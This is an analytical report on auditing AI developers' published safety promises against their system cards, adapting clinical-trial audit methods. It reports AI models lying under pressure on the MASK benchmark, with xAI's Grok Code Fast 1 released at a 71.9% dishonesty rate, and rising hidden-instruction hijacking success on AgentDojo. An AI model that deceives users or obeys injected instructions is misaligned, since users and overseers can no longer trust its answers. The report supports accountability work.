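Developers sometimes change a framework without issuing a new version. Zhu found nine cases in which a developer had replaced the file under an existing version label. Most of the edits were harmless, such as corrected spelling or a repaired link, but Meta had made two material changes in one of the files.

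Meta published version 1.1 of its framework in February 2025. By 28 March, a different file had the same version number, so two auditors could each cite version 1.1 correctly and still disagree about what Meta had promised. Meta had deleted the words "match or" from the description of which models the framework covered, so it no longer applied to models that only matched the most capable ones. Meta had also replaced "a catastrophic outcome" with "a threat scenario" as the event that would stop a release.

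A trial registry prevents this confusion by dating every edit. Outsiders can get similar protection by saving each file with a hash, a short code calculated from its contents that changes if anyone alters the file. Zhu's collection includes a hash for every file retrieved. This helps only if someone saves the first version before the developer replaces it.

### Marked-up comparisons and written justifications

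The most reliable account of a revision is a redline, a copy of the new text with every addition and deletion marked. Anthropic published one for five of its eight RSP revisions up to July 2026, though not for the rewrite. To test how much a redline adds, Zhu traced the small revision from version 3.0 to 3.1 in full and found five material changes, all visible in the redline. Someone who had only Anthropic's written summaries would have missed one change and learned only the general subject of another. The missed change affected which internal models a Risk Report has to cover, which an auditor looking for a missing report would need to know.

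A justification explains why the developer revised the framework, and a single sincere reason can cover dozens of edits without identifying each one. By Zhu's count, Anthropic's account of version 3.0 was more than 14,000 words long, yet readers could not fully identify two-thirds of the changes from it. Google DeepMind's 358-word account of version 3.1 of its own framework did better.

In the changelog for its Frontier Compliance Framework, Anthropic wrote that in March 2026 it had revised the risk tiers for all four categories of risk "to better align with our evolving threat models and capability assessments". Readers can't tell from this whether any tier became easier or harder to reach. They also can't compare the new tiers with the old ones, because Anthropic had removed the three earlier versions from the site that hosts the documents by the time Zhu collected them.

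A reason of this kind would satisfy California's SB 53, which requires the new text and a justification. The EU's Code of Practice calls for a changelog describing how the framework changed as well as why, and developers must send each update to the EU's AI Office within five business days, so the AI Office can compare the versions itself. Zhu proposes requiring developers everywhere to list each material change and its direction, and would accept a redline as meeting this requirement.

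A list of changes would often be more useful than a redline, which shows every edit but not which ones matter or weaken a promise. For a complete rewrite like version 3.0, a redline would mark most of the text, and readers would still have to work out which new passage had replaced which old one. A table pairing each old commitment with its replacement would make that much easier.

Anthropic already keeps a record of this sort for its Frontier Safety Roadmap. When it completes or significantly changes a goal, it moves the old wording to an archive page, *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*. In October 2026, it archived a goal on testing its own safeguards, keeping the wording set on 19 February and the original target date of 1 January 2027. An auditor could check that goal almost as easily as a clinical trial's registered outcome, although Anthropic describes the Roadmap's goals as public targets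 rather than "hard commitments".

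## Comparing promised evaluations with published results

Once an auditor knows which version of a safety framework applied to a model, they can use COMPare's coding sheet with a few changes. They list every evaluation the developer promised for that model, record whether each promise applied, and look for the result in the system card.

Suppose a developer promises to test every major model on a virology exam, with its safeguards switched off, and to publish the score. The coder would choose one of four codes:

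| Code | What the coder finds in the system card |
|---|---|
| Reported as promised | A score on the exam with safeguards off |
| Reported with a declared change | A score on a newer exam, with a note that models were getting nearly full marks on the old one |
| Altered without declaration | A score on the promised exam, but with safeguards on and no mention that this differs from the plan |
| Missing | No score and no explanation |

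As in COMPare, a declared change counts as correct reporting even if the reason given for it is weak. This includes cases where a developer openly says it skipped a promised evaluation.

The coder keeps a separate list of undeclared additions, because a developer could add tests on which its model does well while dropping others, and because a new test may be the replacement for a missing one. An extra safety test is usually welcome, unlike an unplanned outcome in a trial, and frameworks name so few tests that most of a typical card would count as additions.

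A registered outcome is already a commitment, so COMPare did not need to record how firm each commitment was. For a framework, the coder has to note whether the developer wrote "will" or "may", and whether it promised to publish the result or only to run the test. Frameworks can also contain rules for acting on a result, such as not releasing a model that fails. A developer can publish a result in full and still break the rule, so each rule needs its own row.

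### Promises that depend on a trigger

COMPare's coders rarely had to decide whether an outcome was due, because trial protocols usually specified when it would be measured, such as blood pressure at 12 months. AI developers often attach a condition instead, for example that they will re-test a model if its performance rises materially. The coder then has to decide whether performance rose enough to meet that condition before looking for the re-test results.

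When a developer promises to test a model only if it has improved materially, outsiders can't easily tell whether a missing test was skipped or never due. The developer decides what words like "materially" mean and holds most of the relevant facts. The condition can also be circular, because someone has to test the model to learn whether it has improved enough to need testing.

xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), in effect since 30 June, has several triggers of this kind. xAI "may" run smaller evaluations after it releases an updated model, after a serious incident, if new uses materially increase the risk, or if it has reason to think its earlier conclusions no longer hold. Outsiders can see a new release and perhaps an incident, but only xAI knows when it has begun to doubt its own conclusions. Because of the word "may", even a public trigger creates no duty to test.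 xAI does make evaluations a precondition for releasing a model to the public, but it names no particular tests.

The coder therefore needs a "cannot tell" entry for triggers, and should calculate the share of missing results with and without the uncertain cases. Suppose a framework contains ten conditional promises. Five triggers were clearly met, three clearly were not, and two are uncertain. The developer published four of the five results that were clearly due and neither of the uncertain ones. The share missing is 1 in 5 (20%) if the uncertain tests were not due, and 3 in 7 (43%) if they were. The coder should report both figures, because giving only one would hide the judgement about the uncertain triggers and readers could not check it.

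### xAI's honesty rule

Checking the MASK limit in xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (20 August 2025) requires no such judgement, because the limit is a dishonesty rate below 1 in 2. MASK compares a model's answers under pressure to lie with its answers to neutral versions of the same questions. AI Lab Watch, a watchdog run by Zach Stein-Perlman, gives an example in *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* (2025). The model is told to act as a marketing assistant for a zoo, and a tourist asks whether the zoo has living woolly mammoths. The benchmark counts the model's answer as a lie if it conflicts with the one it gives outside the marketing role.

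Six days later came xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025), for a model meant to write and run code over many steps. On the adapted sheet, the comparison looks like this:

| Framework, 20 August | Model card, 26 August | Code |
|---|---|---|
| Uses four named benchmarks of dangerous knowledge and hacking skill | Results for all four | Reported as promised |
| May use MASK | Dishonesty rate of 71.9% | Reported as promised |
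| May use a test of sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with a user's mistakes | Left out, and xAI says so | Declared change |
| Will deploy only if dishonesty on MASK is below 50% | Released at 71.9%, with no mention of the rule | Undeclared departure from a rule |
| Will deploy only if the model answers fewer than 1 in 20 restricted biology and chemistry queries | No such rate | Missing, though xAI had not firmly promised to publish it |

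The additions would include xAI's tests of whether the model refuses harmful requests and whether attackers can hijack it, none of which appear in the framework.

xAI explained in the card why the MASK result did "not currently pose serious concerns". The model was for coding, and xAI did not expect people to use it widely as a general assistant. It suggested that its safety training might be partly responsible, because it taught the model to answer any query without clear intent to do something prohibited. Earlier in the same card, however, xAI had justified running its usual evaluations by pointing out that people could use the model for general chat.

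Gallagher summarises this as an argument that the threshold did not apply to a coding model. But xAI never mentioned the threshold in the card. Its explanation was about the risk, so readers would have to open the framework to learn that the threshold existed.

AI Lab Watch says the rule applied "full stop, not conditional on capabilities or use case", and the sentence setting the threshold does read that way. But near the end of the framework, xAI says that for some types of release, the benefits of deployment may outweigh the risks identified by a particular benchmark. xAI could have cited this clause to justify the release, but it did not, so a reader cannot tell whether it made an exception, believed the rule did not cover coding models, or overlooked the rule. One sentence in the card acknowledging the rule and explaining the exception would have made this a declared change.

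Stein-Perlman told The Information, which reported the finding that September, that xAI was violating its policy and "trying to do so quietly". The documents do not establish that. xAI published the 71.9% in its own table and wrote that it was higher than the rate for its previous model, Grok 4, leaving out only the rule that made the number important.

The short gap between the framework and the card also means that xAI may have known the result when it published the rule. In a clinical trial, that would cast doubt on the whole plan. It matters less here because xAI's model failed the rule, an outcome that a company fitting the rule to its results would probably have avoided.

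An auditor can record the discrepancy without settling how dangerous the model was, and MASK is a poor guide to that danger. AI Lab Watch argues that the benchmark mostly measures whether a model will support a false claim when its instructions push it to, which has little to do with whether it would secretly pursue its own goals. The threshold was also lenient, since a model can evade a question without either lying or being honest. On an earlier run, Grok 2 lied 63% of the time and was honest only 14% of the time. Gallagher, on the other hand, argues that the risk of losing control may be greater for a coding agent than for a chatbot, so it is strange to be reassured that the model was built for coding.

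xAI's next result was just inside the limit. In xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025), from November, the dishonesty rate is 49% for the version that reasons before answering and 46% for the version that does not. (Gallagher gives the 49% as an honesty rate, but it is the share of lies.) With 1,000 questions, the margin of error on 49% is about three percentage points either way, so the result does not show with much confidence that the model's underlying rate is below half. xAI's rule had no safety margin, so the coder would still record that the model met it.

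The restricted-query rule is harder to code for Grok 4.1. xAI reported that its input filter missed 3% of prohibited biology questions and 0% of prohibited chemistry questions. These figures rose to 20% and 12% when users added text designed to trick the filter. The model may refuse some of the questions that the filter misses, so the share it answers could be lower. The first pair of figures therefore satisfies the 1-in-20 limit, assuming that xAI used the same set of questions as in its rule. The second pair is inconclusive, and the framework does not specify whether the limit applies under attack.

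Later MASK figures look much better, but xAI also changed the test:

| Model | Card | Version of MASK | Dishonesty rate | Release rule in force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok Code Fast 1 | August 2025 | Standard | 71.9% | Below 50% |
| Grok 4.1 (reasoning) | November 2025 | Standard | 49% | Below 50% |
| Grok 4.20 (single agent) | April 2026 | "Modified", without details | 27% | Below 50% |
| Grok 4.5 | July 2026 | Regraded, with an explanation | 0.67% | None |

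xAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026) explains in a footnote that the new grading no longer counts an answer as a lie when the model is obviously playing a role. That is a sensible correction, and the zoo's marketing assistant might well be such a case, but nobody can now tell how much of the fall from 27% to 0.67% came from a more honest model. xAI calls the new figure "a release indicator rather than a pass/fail result". It had dropped the MASK threshold from its framework two weeks earlier, so the model no longer had to meet it.

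### Tests that vanished between two Grok cards

The Grok 4.1 card, from 17 November 2025, has 21 separate measures. Sixteen of them reappear in xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), from 7 April, and these five do not:

| Measure | Result for Grok 4.1 | Grok 4.20 card | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| BioLP-Bench, which tests whether a model can find mistakes in laboratory protocols | 37% correct | No result | None |
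| Restricted biology questions the filter missed | 3% | No figure | None |
| The same, with attempts to trick the filter | 20% | No result | None |
| Restricted chemistry questions the filter missed | 0% | No figure | None |
| The same, with attempts to trick the filter | 12% | No result | None |

None of the five gaps is a declared retirement. xAI explained only one, the missing MASK result for Grok 4.20's multi-agent mode, in which several copies of the model work together. Running MASK means replacing the model's standing instructions, which would have interfered with the individual agents' instructions.

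A developer does not have to repeat the tests in its previous card, but xAI's framework gives some reason to expect it here. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), the version in force that April, still listed BioLP-Bench among the benchmarks xAI uses and allowed deployment only if a model answered fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries. xAI reserved the right to revise its list of benchmarks. It had not firmly promised to publish the results, so a strict coder would mark all five as missing from the card but only as possible breaches of the framework. Either way, readers of the Grok 4.20 card could not check whether the model met the 1-in-20 limit.

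In the new card, xAI repeated word for word its earlier claim that the filter "refuses almost all direct requests" for restricted knowledge, but only the earlier card had a table of figures to support it. xAI also kept a statement that its model does worse than people on a set of genetic cloning problems, although the new table gives 67% for the model and 60% for people. Coders should therefore check a card's text against its tables before accepting that it reports a result.

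A test can also change while keeping its name. In the Grok 4.1 card, Grok 4 scores 60% on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about practical laboratory work. In the Grok 4.20 card, the same model scores 55% on a test with the same name. The earlier card has a note that xAI used only the text questions, and the later one does not, so xAI may have added the questions with images. That would be a good reason for the change, but the later card does not include it. A coder who matched only test names would mark this test as reported.

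The Grok 4.20 card has nine new measures, including how well the model judges its own certainty and how often it acts against its user or against xAI. They cover more of the model's behaviour than the earlier card did, and not all of the results are favourable to xAI. Results on some of the older measures also got worse. On AgentDojo, which tests whether hidden instructions can hijack a model, attacks succeeded 33% of the time, up from 5% for the reasoning version of Grok 4.1. xAI reported the two figures in separate cards, so readers would have to compare the cards to notice the increase.

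The Grok 4.5 card from July also omits AgentDojo, CyBench (a set of hacking challenges), AgentHarm (which tests whether a model carries out malicious tasks) and MakeMeSay (a test of manipulation). The card has new hacking tests but no explanation of what happened to the old ones. Grok 4.3 came out between Grok 4.20 and Grok 4.5, so a full audit would have to trace when each test disappeared. By July the framework no longer named any benchmarks, so an auditor would have had no specific promise to compare the card with.

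Cards can also change after publication. According to AI Lab Watch, xAI first credited the UK AI Security Institute with testing Grok 4's hacking abilities, then removed the institute's name from the card on 21 or 22 August 2025 but kept the claim about outside testing. The card still gave 20 August as the date of its last update. xAI has since become more open about such edits. Its *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) has a dated changelog, in which xAI lists MASK among four evaluations whose results it corrected five days after publication. The entry does not give the old figures, so coders still need to save a copy of each card on the day it appears.

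### Two releases from Google

Google's February 2026 update to Deep Think is a much harder case than the MASK rule. The applicable version of the plan is easy to establish, because Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety* page lists version 3.0 of its framework as current from September 2025 until April 2026. Under that version, a material increase in performance triggered new evaluations.

The updated mode scored more than twice as high as Gemini 3 Pro on ARC-AGI-2. That difference looks material, but it may exaggerate how much the update itself added, because the fair baseline would be the previous version of Deep Think. Zvi Mowshowitz recounts in *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose* (2026) that Google first relied on its evaluations of Gemini 3 Pro, then changed its position. Google then said that the framework did not strictly require new tests, but that it had run additional ones anyway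 and was satisfied that the model was safe to launch.

Later evidence makes Google's first answer look wrong. Google launched Gemini 3.1 Pro a week after the update and said that the "upgraded core intelligence" behind the new model had first appeared in Deep Think, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). Mowshowitz describes the updated Deep Think as a way of running Gemini 3.1 Pro. If so, the published evaluations, presumably those in Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), covered a different model from the one people were using.

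A careful coder would still enter "cannot tell" for the trigger, because Google decides what is material and has said that this update was not. If the trigger was met, the result should be coded as missing at launch. Google published benchmark scores for the updated mode, but Mowshowitz found no safety results with them. Google's assurance about additional tests does not change this coding, just as COMPare could not credit a result that researchers had measured but not published. The card for Gemini 3.1 Pro included a short summary of the framework tests, so the results were most likely a week late. Mowshowitz complains that they also lacked detail.

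Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 and had published no model card for it by 9 April, as Nolan and Kahn (2025) reported in *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report*. Under the 2023 White House pledges, Google had agreed to publish a report, including safety evaluations, for every major public release more powerful than the current state of the art. Nolan and Kahn think Gemini 2.5 Pro almost certainly qualified. Google had called it its most capable model and said it led common benchmarks "by meaningful margins", so the company would have had trouble arguing that the pledge did not apply.

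Google told journalists, first on 2 April, that it had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming". This falls short of the open deferrals that COMPare exempted, because Google made the statement only to journalists and gave no date for the report.

The pledge, as Nolan and Kahn quote it, has no deadline either, so the coder has to set one. The day of release seems reasonable, since people can use the model from then on, but this deadline is the coder's rule and not Google's promise. Under that rule, the card was missing on 9 April and late when it came out. OpenAI's Deep Research, a tool that searches the web and writes reports, would get the same code, because OpenAI released its system card weeks after the product. A sheet with only "reported" and "missing" would lose this information, so coders should record the date each result appeared.

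In Seoul in 2024, Google promised to explain how, "if at all", outsiders such as governments take part in assessing its models. Nolan and Kahn asked whether the UK or US government institutes had tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Google's statement did not address this. The promise was also conditional, so Google's silence could mean that no such testing took place or that Google had not disclosed it.

### Scores and watchdogs

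People noticed the cases so far by chance. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) made the most systematic attempt to check companies against their own promises, in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*. They divided the eight White House commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the pledges, and scored all 16 signatories. A company earned a point if its own public documents up to the end of 2024 showed that it had done what the indicator described.

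The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, with 83%, and Apple lowest, with 13%, although Apple signed in July 2024, a year after the first group. Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, the files needed to run a copy of the model. The average there was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero.

A zero means that Wang and colleagues found no adequate public evidence that a company had kept its promise, not that the company broke it. A company could have excellent security and good reasons not to describe it. Only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, was a promise to publish anything. Its seven indicators, which include reporting safety evaluations and adversarial testing, are the part of the study closest to an outcome audit.

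Even those seven could not show that a test was missing. Each company received one score per indicator, not one per model, so a company could apparently earn the point with a thorough report on one model and publish nothing about the next. The pledges also don't name particular tests. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments state what evidence would show a company had met them.

The Midas Project, the watchdog group behind Gallagher's article, examines individual models and rules. Its public dashboard, Watchtower, tracks changes to companies' safety policies and apparent violations of them. Cases include the Grok and Deep Think releases and a dispute over the safeguards for OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex. The group had earlier checked the 16 original signatories of the Seoul pledges. According to *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short* (2025), a press release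 reprinted by Journal of Cyber Policy, most of the 16 had not met every part of the promise.

Watchtower is the nearest thing to continuous monitoring, and it has found discrepancies that the companies had not pointed out. But it is a collection of violations, so nobody can use it to calculate a discrepancy rate like COMPare's without also counting the promises that companies kept. Gallagher also sorts the cases under headings such as "evading the rules" and "ignoring the rules", which imply a motive that the documents cannot confirm. The small errors about xAI's reasoning and the 49% figure would have been easier to catch if each verdict came with a coding sheet showing quotations of the promise and the result side by side.

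Other projects score how complete a developer's disclosures are. STREAM, a reporting standard from 2025, lists what a developer should disclose about its chemical and biological evaluations, such as how it ran each test and how well human experts did. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which partly inspired the White House study, scores companies on how open they are about things like training data and computing power. Both measure developers against an outside standard, as a reviewer might check a trial report against the CONSORT checklist.

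A card could do very well on such a standard and badly in an outcome audit. If a developer promised six biology tests and described five of them in perfect detail, a completeness check of those five would reveal few problems, but an outcome audit would show that the sixth was missing. Only the outside standard would catch the opposite case, in which a developer promises very little and keeps every promise with a card that contains almost no useful information.

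Nobody has yet published a full COMPare-style audit of system cards. Such an audit would cover every card released in a fixed period, code every promise in force for each model, publish the coding sheets, and invite the developers to correct mistakes. *Silent Revision* has done part of this work by splitting the frameworks into individual commitments. The remaining work is to match those commitments to particular models and find the results. For Grok Code Fast 1, this required two documents, one of nine pages and one of six.

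## Unannounced evaluations and reviewers with inside access

An auditor who compares a system card with a safety framework checks the card against what the developer promised. If the developer runs a new model through a chemistry test it has never mentioned in public, gets a worrying score and publishes nothing, the card will still match the framework. Comparing a trial's plan with its published paper would have missed the deaths in the Nottingham heart trial for the same reason. But the existence of an AI evaluation is much easier to hide than the existence of that trial would have been.

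### What a trial leaves behind

A company can withhold a clinical trial's results, but it will struggle to hide that the trial took place, because too many people know about it. An ethics committee has to approve the trial before it starts, hospitals agree to take part, a pharmacy prepares the drug and the placebo, and dozens or thousands of patients sign consent forms. The approval process also leaves records, and the Danish study from 2004 took its protocols from ethics committees' files. The journals' registration rule then added a public record.

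Most AI evaluations need none of this. An engineer with a model, a file of questions and a scoring script can run a benchmark in an afternoon, then change the prompt and run it again, without anyone outside the company hearing about either run. Some evaluations are more like trials. Anthropic, for example, needed human participants to measure how much its model helped novices with tasks relevant to biological weapons. But an ordinary automated test leaves mainly computer logs, which the developer owns.

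Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) write in *Frontier AI Auditing* that outsiders can rarely learn from public information "whether negative findings were softened or withheld". Social media research has the same problem. Facebook employees published a paper reporting that hate speech fell substantially after the platform banned several key accounts at once. Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues (2025) say in *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* that they know of no published Facebook study of an intervention that failed. They point out that outsiders cannot tell whether the bans were the company's first attempt or only the first that seemed to work. They think the second is more likely, but without the company's records they can only guess.

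Bak-Coleman and colleagues also identify a weakness in public plans. A company can try several study designs in private, publicly declare the one that gives the result it wants, and then run the official study. The plan would be dated before the official results but after the private ones. A drug company could in principle do this too, but a secret trial with 500 patients would cost millions and involve hundreds of people, while a private benchmark run takes some computing time.

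### Private attempts on a public leaderboard

Outsiders have been able to count private attempts in at least one case, though it concerns a model's popularity, not its safety. On Chatbot Arena, a public ranking run by LMArena, visitors put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. LMArena turns the votes into scores, much like chess ratings, and developers often quote them when they launch a model.

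Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, found that a few large developers had tested many unreleased variants of their models on Chatbot Arena, but the public ranking showed only those they later released. Meta alone had tested 27 private variants in the months before it launched Llama 4 in April 2025. The team discovered the private variants by sampling the site's contests and asking the anonymous models who had made them.

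A developer that tests many variants may find one that is better, which is ordinary product development, or it may pick one that was merely lucky with its voters. To show the role of luck, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of one model, and the copies received scores 17 points apart. Suppose chance typically moves a score by about 10 points in either direction (one standard deviation). The best of 27 identical copies would then score about 20 points too high on average. A reader who saw only that score could not correct for the other 26.

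LMArena replied that the paper contained factual errors and that its simulations were misleading. It said that its policy on testing unreleased models had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could submit as many models as it liked. It argued that it is not unfair for some developers to submit more models than others, and that listing scores for models the public cannot try makes no sense. It also said that any initial advantage from luck shrinks as visitors keep voting after a model's release.

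The last point is a good one, and it limits the damage on this site, because fresh votes work like a repeat of the experiment on new patients. Several members of Singh's team also worked for Cohere, whose models compete in the same ranking. But LMArena's reply does not really answer the complaint about disclosure, because readers still could not see how many variants a developer had tried. It also depends on the released model being the same as the tested one. Meta had advertised second place for an "experimental" version of Llama 4 tuned for conversation. When LMArena added the version that people could download, it came 32nd. LMArena said that Meta had not interpreted its policy as LMArena expected, and it changed its rules.

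Developers rarely update the scores in system cards with new data, whereas public leaderboards keep collecting votes. They test a model for dangerous abilities, publish the score once and move on to the next model. Outsiders also can't find a developer's other attempts by questioning anonymous models on a public site, because the developer ran them on its own computers.

### What drug regulators' files revealed

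In medicine, a reviewer who has all of the results, including unpublished ones, can make a stronger check than comparing a paper with its plan. In the United States, a company that wants to sell a drug must tell the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) which trials it intends to rely on and submit their protocols before running them. After the trials, the company must hand over the data, and the FDA's statisticians redo the main analysis using the method in the protocol. The agency publishes its reviews of the drugs it approves.

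Erick Turner, a psychiatrist and former FDA reviewer, realised that the agency's reviews could serve as a full set of trial results. In *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy*, Turner, Matthews and colleagues (2008) collected the FDA's verdicts on 74 trials of 12 antidepressants, with 12,564 patients, and searched for a published paper on each trial. Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) did the same for four newer antidepressants in a follow-up with the same main title.

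| | 2008 study | 2022 study |
|---|---|---|
| Trials in the FDA's files | 74 | 30 |
| Positive, according to the FDA | 38 (51%) | 15 (50%) |
| Of these, published as positive | 37 | 15 |
| Negative or questionable, according to the FDA | 36 | 15 |
| Of these, published as such | 3 | 7 |
| Of these, published as if positive | 11 | 2 |
| Of these, never published | 22 | 6 |
| Share of published trials that looked positive | 94% | 71% |
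| Average effect in the FDA's data | 0.31 | 0.24 |
| Average effect in the journals | 0.41 | 0.29 |

Each effect in the last two rows is the difference between drug and placebo, divided by the usual spread between patients. A doctor who had read every paper on the older drugs would have thought nearly all the trials had succeeded, when only about half had, and would have overestimated the average benefit by about a third. The drugs still beat placebo in the FDA's data, so the missing trials made a real effect look larger than it was.

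COMPare's method could have caught some of the 11 trials that were published as if positive, if the coders had found the protocols, but it would have missed the 22 unpublished trials because COMPare started from published papers. Reporting improved for the newer drugs, but it is hard to tell why, because two or three things changed at about the same time, including the registration rule and the 2007 law on reporting results. The drop in exaggeration from about a third to about a fifth could also be partly chance, since there were only 30 newer trials.

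The FDA already knew about the failed trials, but doctors kept reading the misleading papers until Turner's team compared them with the agency's verdicts. So a reviewer with access to all the results protects outsiders only if it can publish its findings or someone else can obtain its files.

### Who could hold a full set for AI

No regulator receives every evaluation that an AI developer runs. Three arrangements, all from the second half of 2026, give a reviewer some of the access that such a job would need. Here they are beside the FDA's:

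| Reviewer | What it may see | What it may publish | What it has to leave out | Could it list unreported evaluations? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FDA, for drug trials | Protocols in advance, data afterwards | Reviews of approved drugs | Trade secrets and patients' details | Yes, for trials behind an application |
| EU AI Office | Documents it demands, and the model itself | Some findings, though it has no duty to publish the files | Trade secrets and other confidential material | Yes, if it asks and the developer kept records |
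| METR at Anthropic | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk teams see | Its findings, without a veto | Material that Anthropic places in agreed sensitive categories | Probably, but perhaps not in public |
| OpenAI's embedded assessors | Material within an agreed scope | Their own findings, perhaps after a delay | Information that OpenAI considers confidential | Only within that scope |

The EU AI Office has the strongest legal position. Martino Lena explains that since August 2026 it has been able to demand documentation from developers, run its own evaluations and request corrective measures. Under the AI Act, it can demand the Model Report and any further information it needs to check compliance, and a developer that refuses risks a fine. The Office could therefore ask for every biology test the developer ran on a model before release, with the results.

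The Office would have to think to ask, though. The Act does not require developers to notify it of each evaluation in advance, as drug companies notify the FDA, so the Office has no list to check the answer against. The Act also protects trade secrets, so the public might never see the reply. Martino Lena similarly complains that developers do not have to disclose their judgement calls as decisions, including when to stop testing. That decision matters because a developer that stops after the first reassuring result and one that stops after the twentieth could file the same Model Report. Martino Lena proposes that the Office keep a public list of the points at which developers make such choices. That list would be a good place to record the number of attempts as well.

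### METR at Anthropic

In October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had started to give METR staff what it calls employee-like access. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors. Anthropic says it therefore wants outsiders to see the material and publish reasoned conclusions. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees have Anthropic equipment, desks and internal tools, with access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic cannot veto their findings, but it can require redactions in predefined categories of sensitive information, and it decides what falls into those categories.

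This is a large change from earlier practice. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR under the old terms. They saw only the company's internal Risk Report from August, and Anthropic could have redacted any part of their review or stopped its publication, though it redacted nothing. Readers might not have heard about a vetoed review, so the old terms could themselves have caused a result to go unreported.

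METR published the first big assessment with deeper access on 5 November. METR staff had worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had before October 2025. METR writes in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that it could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it did so because the information could speed up other developers.

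The redactions are a problem for anyone hoping to check METR's reasoning, but they seem less of a problem for an outcome audit. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. In COMPare's terms, these are declared omissions. METR notes that some redactions are hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to protect, so the table is vague in places.

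During the same visit, METR was able to compare the public version of Anthropic's August Risk Report with a private one, which only someone with inside access could do. According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Anthropic wrote in the public version that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two. It thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR used other numbers in the private report to calculate that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

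Both versions are consistent with a figure under two, and Anthropic's doubts ran partly in each direction. But the public sentence would have left readers more certain than its writers were. The factor of two matters because version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy set a threshold at AI that compresses two years of progress into one. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers agree with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but they think the models may plausibly have crossed the company's early warning threshold by then. Outsiders could not have raised that question by comparing public documents, because the relevant uncertainty was in a document they did not have.

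These reviews now regularly compare private and public versions, a procedure that would be familiar to a medical journal editor. For an earlier Risk Report, from February 2026, METR saw five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public text. The reviewers also had a draft of Anthropic's internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions (METR, *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*). In another review, of the sabotage report for Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) assessed how much Anthropic had redacted and whether its public reasons for doing so were sound.

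With access close to that of Anthropic's own risk teams, METR could probably find many of the evaluations that Anthropic ran and did not report. But METR has been assessing how risky the models are and how fast research is moving. Listing unreported tests would be a separate job for a small team that already has plenty to do. Some entries on the list might also fall into a redaction category, for example if the name of a test revealed a capability that competitors did not know about. METR could then at least say how many entries had been redacted, provided its right to disclose redactions applied.

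### OpenAI's assessors

In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each assessor works within a scope agreed with OpenAI and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed.

The agreed scope of an assessment is the main obstacle to finding unreported evaluations. For example, an assessor invited to study how well OpenAI monitors its models' reasoning would have no particular reason to see the biology team's abandoned tests. A delay in publication matters less if it is short and the assessor can announce it, because outsiders cannot tell an undisclosed delay from the absence of a result.

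These terms still go well beyond OpenAI's earlier practice. For GPT-5, OpenAI arranged for outside teams to test early versions of the model with their own methods, on subjects such as deception and offensive hacking. The company said in a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025) that it reported such findings in its system cards "where possible and relevant". OpenAI decided what was relevant, so readers could not assume that the cards included everything the testers had found.

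Testing a model is also different from reading a company's records. In early 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models for a joint exercise, which METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes. A tester with that access can produce new results that the developer does not control. Those results may expose a danger that the developer missed or left out, but they do not show what the developer had already found.

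The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* counts 449 reports of outside testing by governments, academics and evaluation organisations between March 2023 and August 2026. These are the closest thing to a public set of results that developers did not select, though developers influenced some of them by choosing who could test models before release. Developers can also change their minds about access. Martino Lena notes that Anthropic did not give the UK's AI Security Institute early access to its model Mythos 5.1, a few days before the company committed to embedded evaluators.

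### How complete a list could be

Even a reviewer working inside the company would find it hard to certify that a list of evaluations was complete, because they would have to rule out tests they had not been shown. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance for AI audits. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. They could rule out material deception by the company only at the highest level, and the two highest levels are not yet feasible. Brundage and colleagues recommend the second level as a near-term goal for the leading developers, with more access to private information and less reliance on the company's word.

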